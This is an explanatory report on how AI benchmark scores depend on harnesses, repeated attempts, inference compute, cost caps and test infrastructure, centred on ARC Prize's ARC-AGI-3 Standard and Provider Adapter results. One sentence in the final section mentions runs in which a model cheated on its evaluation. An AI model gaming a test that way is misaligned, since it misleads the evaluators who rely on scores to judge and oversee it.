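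The type of tool matters more than the number of tools. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, mini-swe-agent offers only a command line, whereas Pi and OpenCode add special tools for reading, searching and editing files. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did about equally well with or without the special tools, presumably because a model can already do these things from a command line. A model that couldn't run code would probably do much worse.

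A label that reads only "with tools" covers all of these cases. The effect of the tools can also be hard to separate from that of the rest of the harness. In Starace's test, the simplest harness had a web browser, while the two with a planning stage had a search tool and a text editor instead. Some of the 28 points that Claude Opus 4.7 gained may therefore have come from the different tools rather than the planning.

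## What extra inference compute adds

An evaluator can also raise a score by using more computation on each answer. The gain depends on how the evaluator uses it, and above all on whether the system must choose its own final answer or the grader picks a correct one from several tries.

### Ways to spend more on an answer

The simplest way to use extra inference compute is to have the model reason for longer. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it replies, and with more steps it can try an approach, detect a mistake and start again. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens. Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons for longer, used 138,000 tokens on the same puzzle.

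A model can also follow several lines of reasoning at once. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*, GPT-5.5 Pro is the same model as GPT-5.5 but reasons in parallel. Two names on a leaderboard may therefore refer to the same model run with different amounts of inference compute.

Another option is to run the whole task several times. The evaluator can count a pass if any attempt succeeds, or the system can choose one answer by a vote or with a checker that tests each candidate. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 suit checkers well because each puzzle comes with a few solved examples. If a candidate program can't reproduce those examples, it is wrong, and the system can use the error to write a better one. Chollet and colleagues call this a refinement loop.

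For agents, adding inference compute usually means raising the limit on steps, tokens or minutes, which helps only the runs that would otherwise have hit the limit. A time limit can cancel out the benefit of longer reasoning. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* gives no ARC-AGI-2 score for Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort, because too many requests timed out.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

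If attempts are independent, as in the login example, and each has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Evaluators call this pass@k. When p is 20%, ten attempts give about an 89% chance of at least one success.

To estimate pass@k for a task, an evaluator could make k attempts and see whether any worked, but that gives only a yes or a no. The standard method is to make n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c successes, and calculate:

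pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the share of those groups that contain only failures. Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and 56 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. With the observed 20% success rate, the simpler formula gives 67%. Its results are too low on average because an unlucky count lowers them by more than an equally lucky one raises them.

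The evaluator has to do this for each task and then average the results, because tasks differ in difficulty. Imagine two benchmarks on which a model scores 20% with one attempt. On the first, it has a 20% chance at every task, and ten attempts raise its score to 89%. On the second, it always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, so more attempts leave its score at 20%.

Real benchmarks fall between the two. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists which public tasks the model passed at two levels of reasoning effort, High and Max. On the 120 tasks of ARC-AGI-2, the High run failed 11 and the Max run failed 6. If the failures were independent, the runs would share about half a failed task on average, but they share three. On the 400 tasks of ARC-AGI-1, the High run failed four, and the Max run failed the same four plus one more.

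On ARC-AGI-2, counting a task as passed if either run solved it would raise the Max score from 95% to 97.5%. If the runs had failed independently, the score would have risen to about 99.5%. Repeated runs at a single effort level might add even less, because they would be more alike. A model that misunderstands a task once is likely to misunderstand it again, just as Kimi K3 left out the same GIMP command in two different harnesses.

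### Who picks the right answer

The grader in a pass@k test has the answer key and can ignore every failed attempt. A system that must submit one answer has to identify the correct attempt itself, so its score can be much lower. The table assumes five independent attempts at a question.

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one of five is right | At least three of five are right |
|---|---|---|
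| 20% | 67% | 6% |
| 40% | 92% | 32% |
| 60% | 99% | 68% |
| 80% | Over 99.9% | 94% |

The last column shows the chance that the right answer wins an outright majority. Voting does better than this when the wrong answers are scattered, because two matching right answers can then be enough to win. But if one wrong answer is more common than the right one, extra votes make the result worse.

A checker can do much better, depending on how often it accepts wrong answers. Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, the checker accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones, and the system keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer. The accepted answer is then right with probability p / (p + (1 − p)f). If p is 20% and f is 10%, that is 71%, and further attempts can't improve it. If the checker accepts only 1% of wrong answers, the figure is 96%.

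Published scores don't always distinguish between these cases. The blogger Simon Willison lists OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-6 Astra, which include 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of working out what compiled programs do. If that means four independent attempts at equally hard tasks, a 70% success rate per attempt would be enough. If Astra instead solved the same tasks on every attempt, its rate per attempt would also be 99.2%. Rates between 70% and 99.2% are possible too.

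A pass@4 score counts a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeds, which is reasonable when the user can tell which attempt succeeded. An attacker trying to break into a computer finds out whether an attempt worked and can usually try again, so pass@4 may describe the danger well. It is less suitable for legal opinions, because someone who asks for four of them isn't told which are correct.

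In athletics, a long jumper's best jump counts, while a sprinter gets only one run. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 allow two answers to each test question, so even their ordinary scores benefit slightly from the extra attempt. ARC Prize tries to test people and AI systems with the same procedure, which keeps the comparison between them fair.

### What more spending has bought

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model with 6 samples per task and again with 1,024. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that using 172 times as much compute raised the score from 75.7% to 87.5%, an average of about 1.6 percentage points per doubling. The system could submit only two answers per question, so it had to reduce its 1,024 samples to two without the answer key.

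The table compares this with later results from ARC Prize.

| Change | Test | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 6 to 1,024 samples | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% → 87.5% | $26 → $4,560 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with a refinement loop added | ARC-AGI-2 | 31% → 54% | $0.81 → $31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, low to medium effort | ARC-AGI-2 | 62.2% → 71.7% | $1.68 → $2.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, medium to high effort | ARC-AGI-2 | 71.7% → 72.1% | $2.39 → $2.74 |
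| Claude Opus 4.8, high to max effort | ARC-AGI-1 | 92.0% → 92.5% | $1.04 → $2.33 |
| o3 to o3-pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 6.5% → 4.9% | $0.83 → $7.55 |

The refinement loop gave the biggest gain, 23 points, but the loop came from a harness that the company Poetiq had built for these puzzles, so some of the gain may be due to the software rather than the extra compute. For Opus 4.8, moderate extra reasoning added nine points and the next step up added almost nothing. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says that gains typically level off like this as thinking time increases.

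In the o3-pro result from ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best*, spending nine times as much brought no visible improvement. The result doesn't show that spending more made the answers worse, because the 1.6-point difference is only about two tasks out of 120 and ARC Prize relies on a single run.

More effort can still help on open-ended work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* covers an agent test that scores correctness, analysis and presentation. Opus 5's three highest effort levels took the top three places. They cost $10.41, $14.26 and $17.79 per task, and the most expensive came first.

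On ARC-AGI-3, more reasoning even reduced the total cost. These are ARC Prize's results for Astra in the Standard harness:

| Reasoning effort | Score | Cost of the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 |

The maximum effort setting cost about half as much as no reasoning, probably because a model that reasons longer before each move needs fewer moves, and every move requires another call. The effort setting controls how much the model reasons at each step, so it can be a poor guide to the total compute used in a long task.

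### Whether compute has a zero or a limit

Inference compute has no equivalent of still air, because a model must compute to produce even one token. A setting with no reasoning comes closest, but Astra's most expensive run used that setting, so it would be odd to call the result unassisted. Even without reasoning, large models also do more computation per token than small ones.

Inference compute has no natural upper limit either. The o3 preview scored higher with 1,024 samples than with 6, and there is no reason in that result to think the gains stop at 1,024.

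One way to choose a limit is to use what people are paid to do the same tasks. ARC Prize paid people roughly $5 to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task. For ARC-AGI-3, it paid $12.78 per game attempted, plus a bonus for each game completed. A limit near those amounts would at least be based on something outside AI, although most of the payment was for the participants' time and willingness to take part, not for their thinking.

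ARC Prize has used several spending limits for different purposes. An older version of its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* limits competition entries to $50 of compute for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. For the 2025 Grand Prize, ARC Prize required a score of 85% at about $2.50 per task. Its limit for commercial models is $10,000 per run, or about $83 per task on a set of 120.

### ARC Prize's $10,000 cap

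In 2024, ARC Prize's $10,000 cost cap worked much like the wind limit in athletics. The o3 preview's 75.7% run stayed under the cap and took first place on the public leaderboard. The 87.5% run cost far more, so ARC Prize published the score but did not rank it.

That decision depended on an uncertain price. OpenAI was not yet selling o3, so ARC Prize estimated the cost from the prices of other models. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that the estimate for the larger run rose in 2025 from about $3,000 per task to perhaps $30,000. ARC Prize later lowered it to $4,560. At the highest estimate, the smaller run would have cost about $18,000 in total and exceeded the cap, even though its computation was unchanged.

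ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* still limits spending to $10,000 on any single semi-private run, which uses the unpublished tasks for testing commercial models. All twelve of Astra's published semi-private runs exceeded that limit, costing from $17,332 to $49,791. Astra was not the first model to exceed it, since The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* puts the cost of that earlier model's full evaluation at close to $20,000.

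The policy contains no exception for these runs. It links to the Astra results and describes both harnesses used, so it isn't simply out of date. The leaderboard also still has a note that it shows only systems costing less than $10,000, while ARC Prize's *Results* lists Astra among the top scores.

Long games make every ARC-AGI-3 run expensive, so ARC Prize may have relaxed the cap for that benchmark without rewriting the rule. AI companies may have paid for the runs by donating credits, which the policy allows. The runs would still exceed the cap if it applies to retail prices, which ARC Prize uses to report costs.

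In practice, ARC Prize now labels expensive runs with their cost instead of excluding them. This fits the view of its co-founder François Chollet that companies may use different settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Labelling is defensible, but a written cap that doesn't apply to the leading results is worse than no cap, because readers may assume that every score meets it.

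### Falling prices and a fixed cap

Even a strictly enforced dollar cap would allow higher scores over time. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, $10,000 buys a result that would have cost $130,000 a year earlier and $1.7 million two years earlier.

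The rate of decline varies a lot with the test and the starting point. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another study that found yearly falls of 24.5-fold and 3.2-fold on two mathematics tests.

According to ARC Prize's figures, the cost of scoring about 88% on ARC-AGI-1 fell about 6,800-fold in roughly a year and a half, from $4,560 per task for the o3 preview (87.5%) to $0.67 for Claude Opus 4.8 at low effort (88.0%) by mid-2026. The preview's cheaper run cost $26 per task, 39 times as much as Opus 4.8, and scored 12 points lower.

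These falls come from both cheaper computing and better models, but only cheaper computing counts as assistance. A new model that reaches the same score with fewer tokens has itself improved, like a sprinter who runs faster in the same wind. But if the whole 13-fold fall came from cheaper tokens, a budget that paid for one attempt last year would pay for 13 this year, and a model with a 20% chance of success per attempt would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

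The newest models can also cost more per token. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that output tokens cost $50 per million for Astra and $20 per million for GPT-5.6 Sol. If output were the only expense, $10,000 would buy 500 million tokens from Sol and 200 million from Astra. Under a fixed dollar cap, a new model can therefore score higher even though the cap buys less computation.

A dollar cap may hardly matter for models that people run on their own machines, because once someone owns the graphics card, another attempt costs little more than electricity. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* finds that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less.

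### Dollars, tokens, time or operations

A dollar cap is easy to apply and covers every kind of extra compute, including parallel attempts. But a run's cost depends on what companies charge, so a price cut could make a previously ineligible run eligible.

Token caps avoid that problem. They also reveal differences in token use that price lists don't show. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*, Claude Opus 4.7 cost 30% to 40% more per task than Opus 4.6 at the same price per token, which suggests that it used more tokens. But the same token cap can allow different models different amounts of computation. A model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter it uses, so a model using ten times as many parameters does about ten times the computation for the same number of tokens.

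Users care how long a task takes, and comparing times can show a model's clear advantage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. A 40-minute limit for both would probably have widened the gap. But a time limit does little to restrict parallel work. The o3 preview's larger run used 172 times the compute of the smaller one but took only about 11 times as long, at 13.8 minutes per task instead of 1.3. Users can also pay for speed. OpenAI's coding product Codex offered GPT-5.5 in a mode that ran 1.5 times as fast for 2.5 times the price.

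A count of arithmetic operations is the closest equivalent to a wind reading, because it measures a physical process and doesn't depend on prices or hardware speed. Outside evaluators usually can't make that count for commercial models, because the makers rarely publish the number of parameters. They can instead record tokens, cost and time together. ARC Prize had a token count for the o3 preview (5.7 billion for the larger run), so it could recalculate the cost when its price assumption changed.

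## How AI leaderboards separate assisted from unassisted results

Since September 2026, ARC Prize has published leading models' ARC-AGI-3 scores from two harnesses. It added the second harness after a dispute with OpenAI over how much earlier reasoning a model should keep during a game. OpenAI's latest model now leads in one harness and Anthropic's in the other.

### The plain harness

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026. At each step of a game, the model receives a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, written out as text, and a set of actions to choose from. It gets no list of objects, no rules and no stated goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*).

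ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking, for each level, the median number of actions among the players who completed it. A score of 100% means completing every level of every game in no more actions than that level's median.

Anyone can play ARC Prize's 25 public games. The semi-private set had 55 games when ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 4.8. Scores from the two sets aren't interchangeable. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private games, even though ARC Prize considers the public games harder.

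At first, ARC Prize ran every commercial model in one plain harness, without tools such as code execution or web search, and kept custom harnesses off its verified leaderboard. The paper that introduced the test gives the example of a custom harness that a team at Duke University had designed around a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The average score from such a harness therefore depends heavily on which games are in the test.

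Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that Opus 4.6 led the launch results in the plain harness with 0.50%. In the same harness, Sol scored 7.8% on 9 July and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July.

### OpenAI's two settings

Five days later, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of Sol's low score to the harness. Sol had done well at other games, so OpenAI examined its attempts at the benchmark and found two ways the harness removed the model's memory.

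The harness discarded the text of Sol's private reasoning after every action. On its next turn, Sol had its past moves and the brief notes it had written with them, but not the plans and deductions behind them, so it had to work out the game again before each move.

The second was "rolling truncation", in which the harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A single grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation could hold at most 42 grids at a time, while some games last for hundreds of moves.

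OpenAI then ran the public games through its own API with two settings that it also uses in ChatGPT and Codex. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation. Compaction summarises old context when the conversation grows too long, instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output tokens fell to about a sixth. The fall in tokens supports OpenAI's explanation, since a model that can see its earlier reasoning doesn't have to repeat it.

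For comparison, OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. People who fail a level or take more actions than the baseline lose marks too.

Zeng and colleagues ran Sol on the same public games in their own harness, Schema. In Schema, the model writes a program that imitates the game, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. Sol's score depended enormously on the harness:

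| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's plain harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's API with retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.4% |

For the Schema score, the researchers reran any game on which Sol scored below 80, using maximum reasoning effort, and kept the better result. They reported the score themselves, and ARC Prize has not verified it.

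On the same games, Sol's score roughly tripled to reach OpenAI's 38.3%. Comparing that figure with Sol's official 7.8% makes the improvement look fivefold, because the 7.8% comes from the semi-private games. The Decoder ran a headline on OpenAI's claim that Sol had beaten Opus 5, whose official score was 30.2%. That comparison can't show which model was better, because the two scores come from different games and different harnesses.

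### Chollet's line

ARC Prize replied that its standard approach left out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. But its co-founder François Chollet accepted part of OpenAI's case. The Decoder reports that he ruled out harnesses that were "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contained knowledge of its format, but allowed general API settings that every user can switch on and that weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3. Retained reasoning and compaction meet that description.

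Chollet draws the line according to where the help came from, regardless of how much it raises the score. This makes sense because a company that designs an API for millions of users has little to gain from tailoring it to one set of puzzles. ARC Prize uses similar reasoning to choose which commercial models to test. It normally requires their APIs to earn more than $10 million a month, since it expects companies with that much business to need models that work well beyond a single benchmark.

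The weakness is that outsiders can't easily tell why a company developed a feature. A company could add a useful general setting partly because it raised a benchmark score, and the setting would still be available to everyone.

Chollet also acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue". The plain harness may already have had this problem. According to The Decoder, among the disputed points was whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features already in Claude's API. If so, Claude may have had a better memory than Sol in what was supposed to be the same test condition.

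### What the two harnesses keep and discard

ARC Prize published its first pair of labelled results with GPT-6 Astra in September. In both harnesses, the model receives the current grid, reasons about it and replies with an action and an optional note. The harness then carries out the action and collects the next grid. The two harnesses differ in what they send back to the model with that grid.

Suppose on move 20 the model works out that a blue block opens a door, but its note mentions only the block's position. In the Standard harness, the model can read that note on move 21 but no longer has the deduction about the door. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the deduction available to the model, although ARC Prize can't read it because the company hides the model's reasoning.

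| Information | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Current grid | Sent to the model | Sent to the model |
| Notes the model chose to write | Kept | Kept |
| Private reasoning | Discarded after each action | Kept between requests |
| Old messages in a long conversation | Dropped, if the July method still applies | Summarised |
| Code execution and web search | Off by default | Off by default |

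The Standard harness is probably the one OpenAI criticised in July, or very close to it. Around the beginning of June, ARC Prize changed its default prompt to invite models to carry context forward alongside their actions. Sol's test came after that change, and OpenAI mentioned the resulting notes when it described the July harness. The September harness also keeps visible notes and discards private reasoning. The Next Web treats Sol's 7.8% as a Standard result.

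ARC Prize doesn't say in its report on Astra whether the Standard harness still truncates conversations by dropping the oldest messages, or at what length. A different cut-off could have helped Astra, so the comparison with Sol's 7.8% is reasonable but may not be exact.

### GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning

ARC Prize ran Astra at every reasoning setting in both harnesses. The scores below are for the semi-private games, and the costs are for whole runs.

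| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter score | Provider Adapter cost | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
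| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |

The best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings. At the same setting, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 to 80 points.

The Provider Adapter runs cost less than the Standard runs at every level. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same level, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. Across all runs, they were about 3.7 times as fast. Extra inference compute therefore can't explain why the adapter helped, and a cap on spending would exclude the Standard runs first.

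More reasoning raised the Standard score considerably but hardly affected the Provider Adapter score, partly because scores so close to 100% have little room to rise.

In the Standard results, Astra oddly did worse at low effort than with no reasoning. Without private reasoning, it may have worked through problems in its visible notes, which the Standard harness keeps. At low effort, it may have done some of that work in private reasoning, which the harness discarded.

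The adapter's 61.5-point gain with reasoning switched off is harder to explain, because a model that does no private reasoning has none to retain. Compaction could account for much of the gain if the Standard harness was still deleting old messages, but ARC Prize's table gives only the combined effect of the adapter's features.

Astra's best-known comparison with people also depends on the adapter. With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The adapter may make this comparison fairer, because human players also remember what they were thinking one move earlier.

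### The leader depends on the label

By December, newer models had changed the order. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) gives both scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but only the Standard score for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable's other score, 97.7%, comes from ARC Prize's list of results. The list doesn't name the harness, but 97.7% is too high to be Fable's Standard score.

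| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

On ARC-AGI-3, Claude leads in the Standard harness and OpenAI's model leads with the Provider Adapter, so each company can accurately say that its model came first.

The Provider Adapter scores of these four models lie within 2.5 points, and ARC Prize relies on a single run, so such small differences may not recur if the test is repeated. The Standard scores span 31 points, which makes the Standard harness more useful now for telling the leading models apart, whatever the merits of its memory limits.

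### One interface or each company's own

ARC Prize wants the Standard harness to give every company's model the same information through the same interface. If each company uses its own memory system, a higher score may come from better software around a weaker model. ARC Prize also believes an artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system able to learn any skill as efficiently as a human, should manage with its own notes.

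A model deserves credit for being able to write down what it will need later, and Astra's notes were unusually precise. In one game, it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stood for the mechanisms with those colour numbers.

OpenAI objects that it trains and sells its models with their private reasoning intact. A harness that deletes the reasoning after every action tests them under conditions that users of ChatGPT and Codex don't encounter. OpenAI says one of its models had earlier scored surprisingly low on another public benchmark because the harness dropped reasoning messages.

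OpenAI benefits when evaluators use its preferred settings, but its argument is still a good one. The Standard harness isn't neutral, because the same interface doesn't affect every model equally. Discarding private reasoning has little effect on a model that writes its important conclusions in visible notes, but it greatly hurts a model that leaves them in its private reasoning.

The Next Web argues that an assembled system scored 99.9%, whereas the product on sale is a model. But the article also acknowledges that any developer can use the API features in the adapter, which makes the distinction less clear. The Provider Adapter score is more relevant to customers who plan to use those features, while the Standard score shows how well models cope with the same limited memory.

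Publishing both the "Standard" and "Provider Adapter" scores is better than choosing one, but the "Standard" label is more specific. It refers to one interface, while "Provider Adapter" covers whatever context features each company has designed, and those can change. At Astra's launch, OpenAI introduced an experimental feature in Codex that lets the model keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session. OpenAI planned to turn it on by default within weeks. If a future adapter included such a feature, the model would receive more assistance under the same label.

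### How Astra's label got lost

The label was already weak in OpenAI's own announcement. A table showed Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2%. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had run in its API harness with two changed settings, but not that the other two scores came from a different harness. The main text gave the 99.9% without qualification and quoted ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, on Astra "effectively reaching human parity", again without naming the harness.

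Press reports then repeated the comparison. The Next Web set 99.9% against 7.8% in its launch story and described human parity on the same basis in a follow-up. It later stated the missing condition and gave the like-for-like comparison, 62.7% against 7.8%. That improvement is still large, but it is 55 points instead of 92. The other 37 points come from moving Astra to a different harness.

The same article mentions a smaller discrepancy between Astra's published score of 99.9% and the 98.6% in a draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch. The draft score matches the adapter run at maximum effort, and the published score matches the run at high effort. OpenAI says in its footnotes that it reports the best score at any effort, so the change probably reflects a different choice of run.

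A brief report can keep the label. On 3 September, Buntz put the 62.7% in a headline, followed by "near-perfect with custom adapter". But coverage of the next model omitted the label again. The headline of a Brazilian news story, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), gives the 100% without mentioning the harness.

ARC Prize's summary of results makes this mistake easier because its single column for ARC-AGI-3 lists GPT-6.2's 100% and GPT-5.6's 7.78% without harness labels. A reader can guess which condition produced those two scores, but not which one produced Claude Sonnet 5.5's 72.44%. Athletics results usually show the wind reading next to the time, so anyone who copies the result is likely to copy both. ARC Prize could do the same by putting an S or a P after each score.

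### Other ways to divide a leaderboard

SWE-bench tests AI systems on repairing real software projects. It has a leaderboard where every model runs in the same harness, mini-swe-agent. It also lists complete systems, whose developers can choose both the model and the harness. This resembles ARC Prize's division, but the developers of a complete system may build a harness specifically for software repair. Under Chollet's distinction, results from such a harness would not count as Provider Adapter results.

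MLPerf, a set of speed tests run by the industry group MLCommons, has two divisions. In the Closed division, entrants must use the same reference model or an equivalent one, so differences in speed come mainly from the hardware and the software that runs the model. In the Open division, they may change the model. The Closed division is meant to compare the equipment around a model, whereas ARC Prize uses its Standard harness to compare the models themselves.

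ARC Prize also accepts systems with custom harnesses on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, as long as they are general-purpose and other people can reproduce them. It reviews submissions lightly but normally doesn't verify them, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores are for the public games. Three entries had reached 99% or more by 29 July, the day OpenAI reported 38.3% for Sol. One of them, baseline1, reported a total cost of $400, or $16 per game.

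Two of ARC Prize's own entries show how much the design of a harness can matter. ARC Prize built as much human intelligence as possible into its "Human Intelligence Harness", and the system scored 95.3%. It also adapted OpenClaw, another agent harness, to play the games with memory and code execution, and that system scored only 5.2%. The board's short descriptions don't name the models, so differences between models may explain part of the gap, but memory and tools were not enough for a high score.

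A community entry can move to the verified leaderboard if ARC Prize selects it. Under the testing policy, its developers must publish the full solution, which must complete a full run in less than 12 hours. ARC Prize then tests it on the semi-private games and accepts the result if the score is within 15 percentage points of the public score. A system that scored 99% on the public games would need at least 84% on the semi-private games, which a harness designed around the public games would probably fail to reach.

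## Which help AI evaluations fail to record

A label such as "Standard" or "Provider Adapter" identifies the harness, but help can also come from the model provider's servers, the test machine, the task files or a weakness in the scoring. Most published results include too little detail for readers to rule out these sources. Some of the effects are tiny, but others can change the conclusion. One estimate of a model's ability differs more than 20-fold depending on how the evaluator treats runs in which the model cheated.

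### Inside the provider's service

Most leading models run on their makers' computers, so a tester sends text to an interface and receives text back. For tests run on its own interface, Anthropic defines the transcript as all the calls sent and responses returned. Even a complete transcript therefore leaves out what happened on the provider's computers.

Features on that side can matter a lot, as retained reasoning and compaction did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize can measure how much such features help, but it can't check what information the hidden reasoning carries from one move to the next.

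Providers also silently switch names such as "gpt-4o" to newer versions of the model, as Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) point out in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*. Two papers written six months apart may therefore have tested different models under the same name. Moghadasi and Ghaderi want testers to record the date of each run so that readers can compare it with the provider's list of changes, but this works only if the provider publishes such a list.

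Open models have a related problem, because several companies may offer the same model. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues note in *Every Eval Ever* (2026) that the same trained network can give different results through different providers, or through different versions of the software that runs it. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues happened to use Llama 3.3 from two providers, one storing the network's numbers in 16 bits and the other in 8. The model scored zero on their hardest setting with both providers. We can infer little from this about stronger models, because a model that already scores zero can't score lower with a different provider.

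Testers also can't control some settings. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues tried to run every model at temperature 0, which makes replies less random. The interfaces for GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 rejected that setting, so both models ran at their makers' default. A report on one of these models may omit the temperature because the tester had no value to report.

An outside tester can record the requests, replies, date, response times and number of tokens billed. The tester can't confirm from these records which version of the model answered, or whether the service made several attempts and returned only one. The results sheet can look complete without this information, just as a 200-metre result can look complete without the wind on the bend.

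Providers can choose to show evaluators more. In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and had access to the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex harness. But METR had to sign a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions or tone, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information.

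### In the test machine

A coding agent usually works in a container, a closed-off environment with its own files and a limited share of a computer's memory and processing power. Anthropic found that these limits affect scores when its own results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, didn't match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's system shut down any container that exceeded the benchmark's recommended memory, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system let containers exceed it briefly.

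For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six sets of resource limits. The model scored 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the recommended amounts strictly enforced.

Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mainly prevented crashes. The share of tasks that failed from infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6 points but the score rose by almost 4, because the model could now succeed with methods that need a lot of memory.

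One task involved fitting a statistical model. Some AI models first installed large data-analysis packages, which under tight limits used up the memory before they had written any of the solution. Others implemented the mathematics themselves and needed much less memory. A generous memory limit therefore helps some models more than others, as a harness does.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where raising memory to five times the baseline increased scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leads under 3 points on coding-agent leaderboards unless the test setups are documented and match.

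Anthropic has also noticed that scores vary with the time of day, probably because busy servers reply more slowly, although it hasn't measured this. A company can reserve hardware for testing its own model, which an outside tester can't easily do. A model may therefore score slightly higher in its maker's tests than in independent ones, even if everyone follows the same written procedure.

Slow replies matter most when the test has a time limit. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes per task, and Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit in 78 of its 642 runs. It still passed in 65 of those runs, because the grader marked whatever the model had written by then. The time limit can therefore have lowered Gemini's score by at most 13 tasks, or 2 percentage points.

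Installed software can also affect a result. In Dan and colleagues' comparison of harnesses, two harnesses, Pi and OpenCode, gave the model one version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, while the grader used another. In 13 of the 5,778 runs, the model rebuilt a software component with its version of Node, and the grader crashed when it tried to use that component. The researchers counted all 13 as failures.

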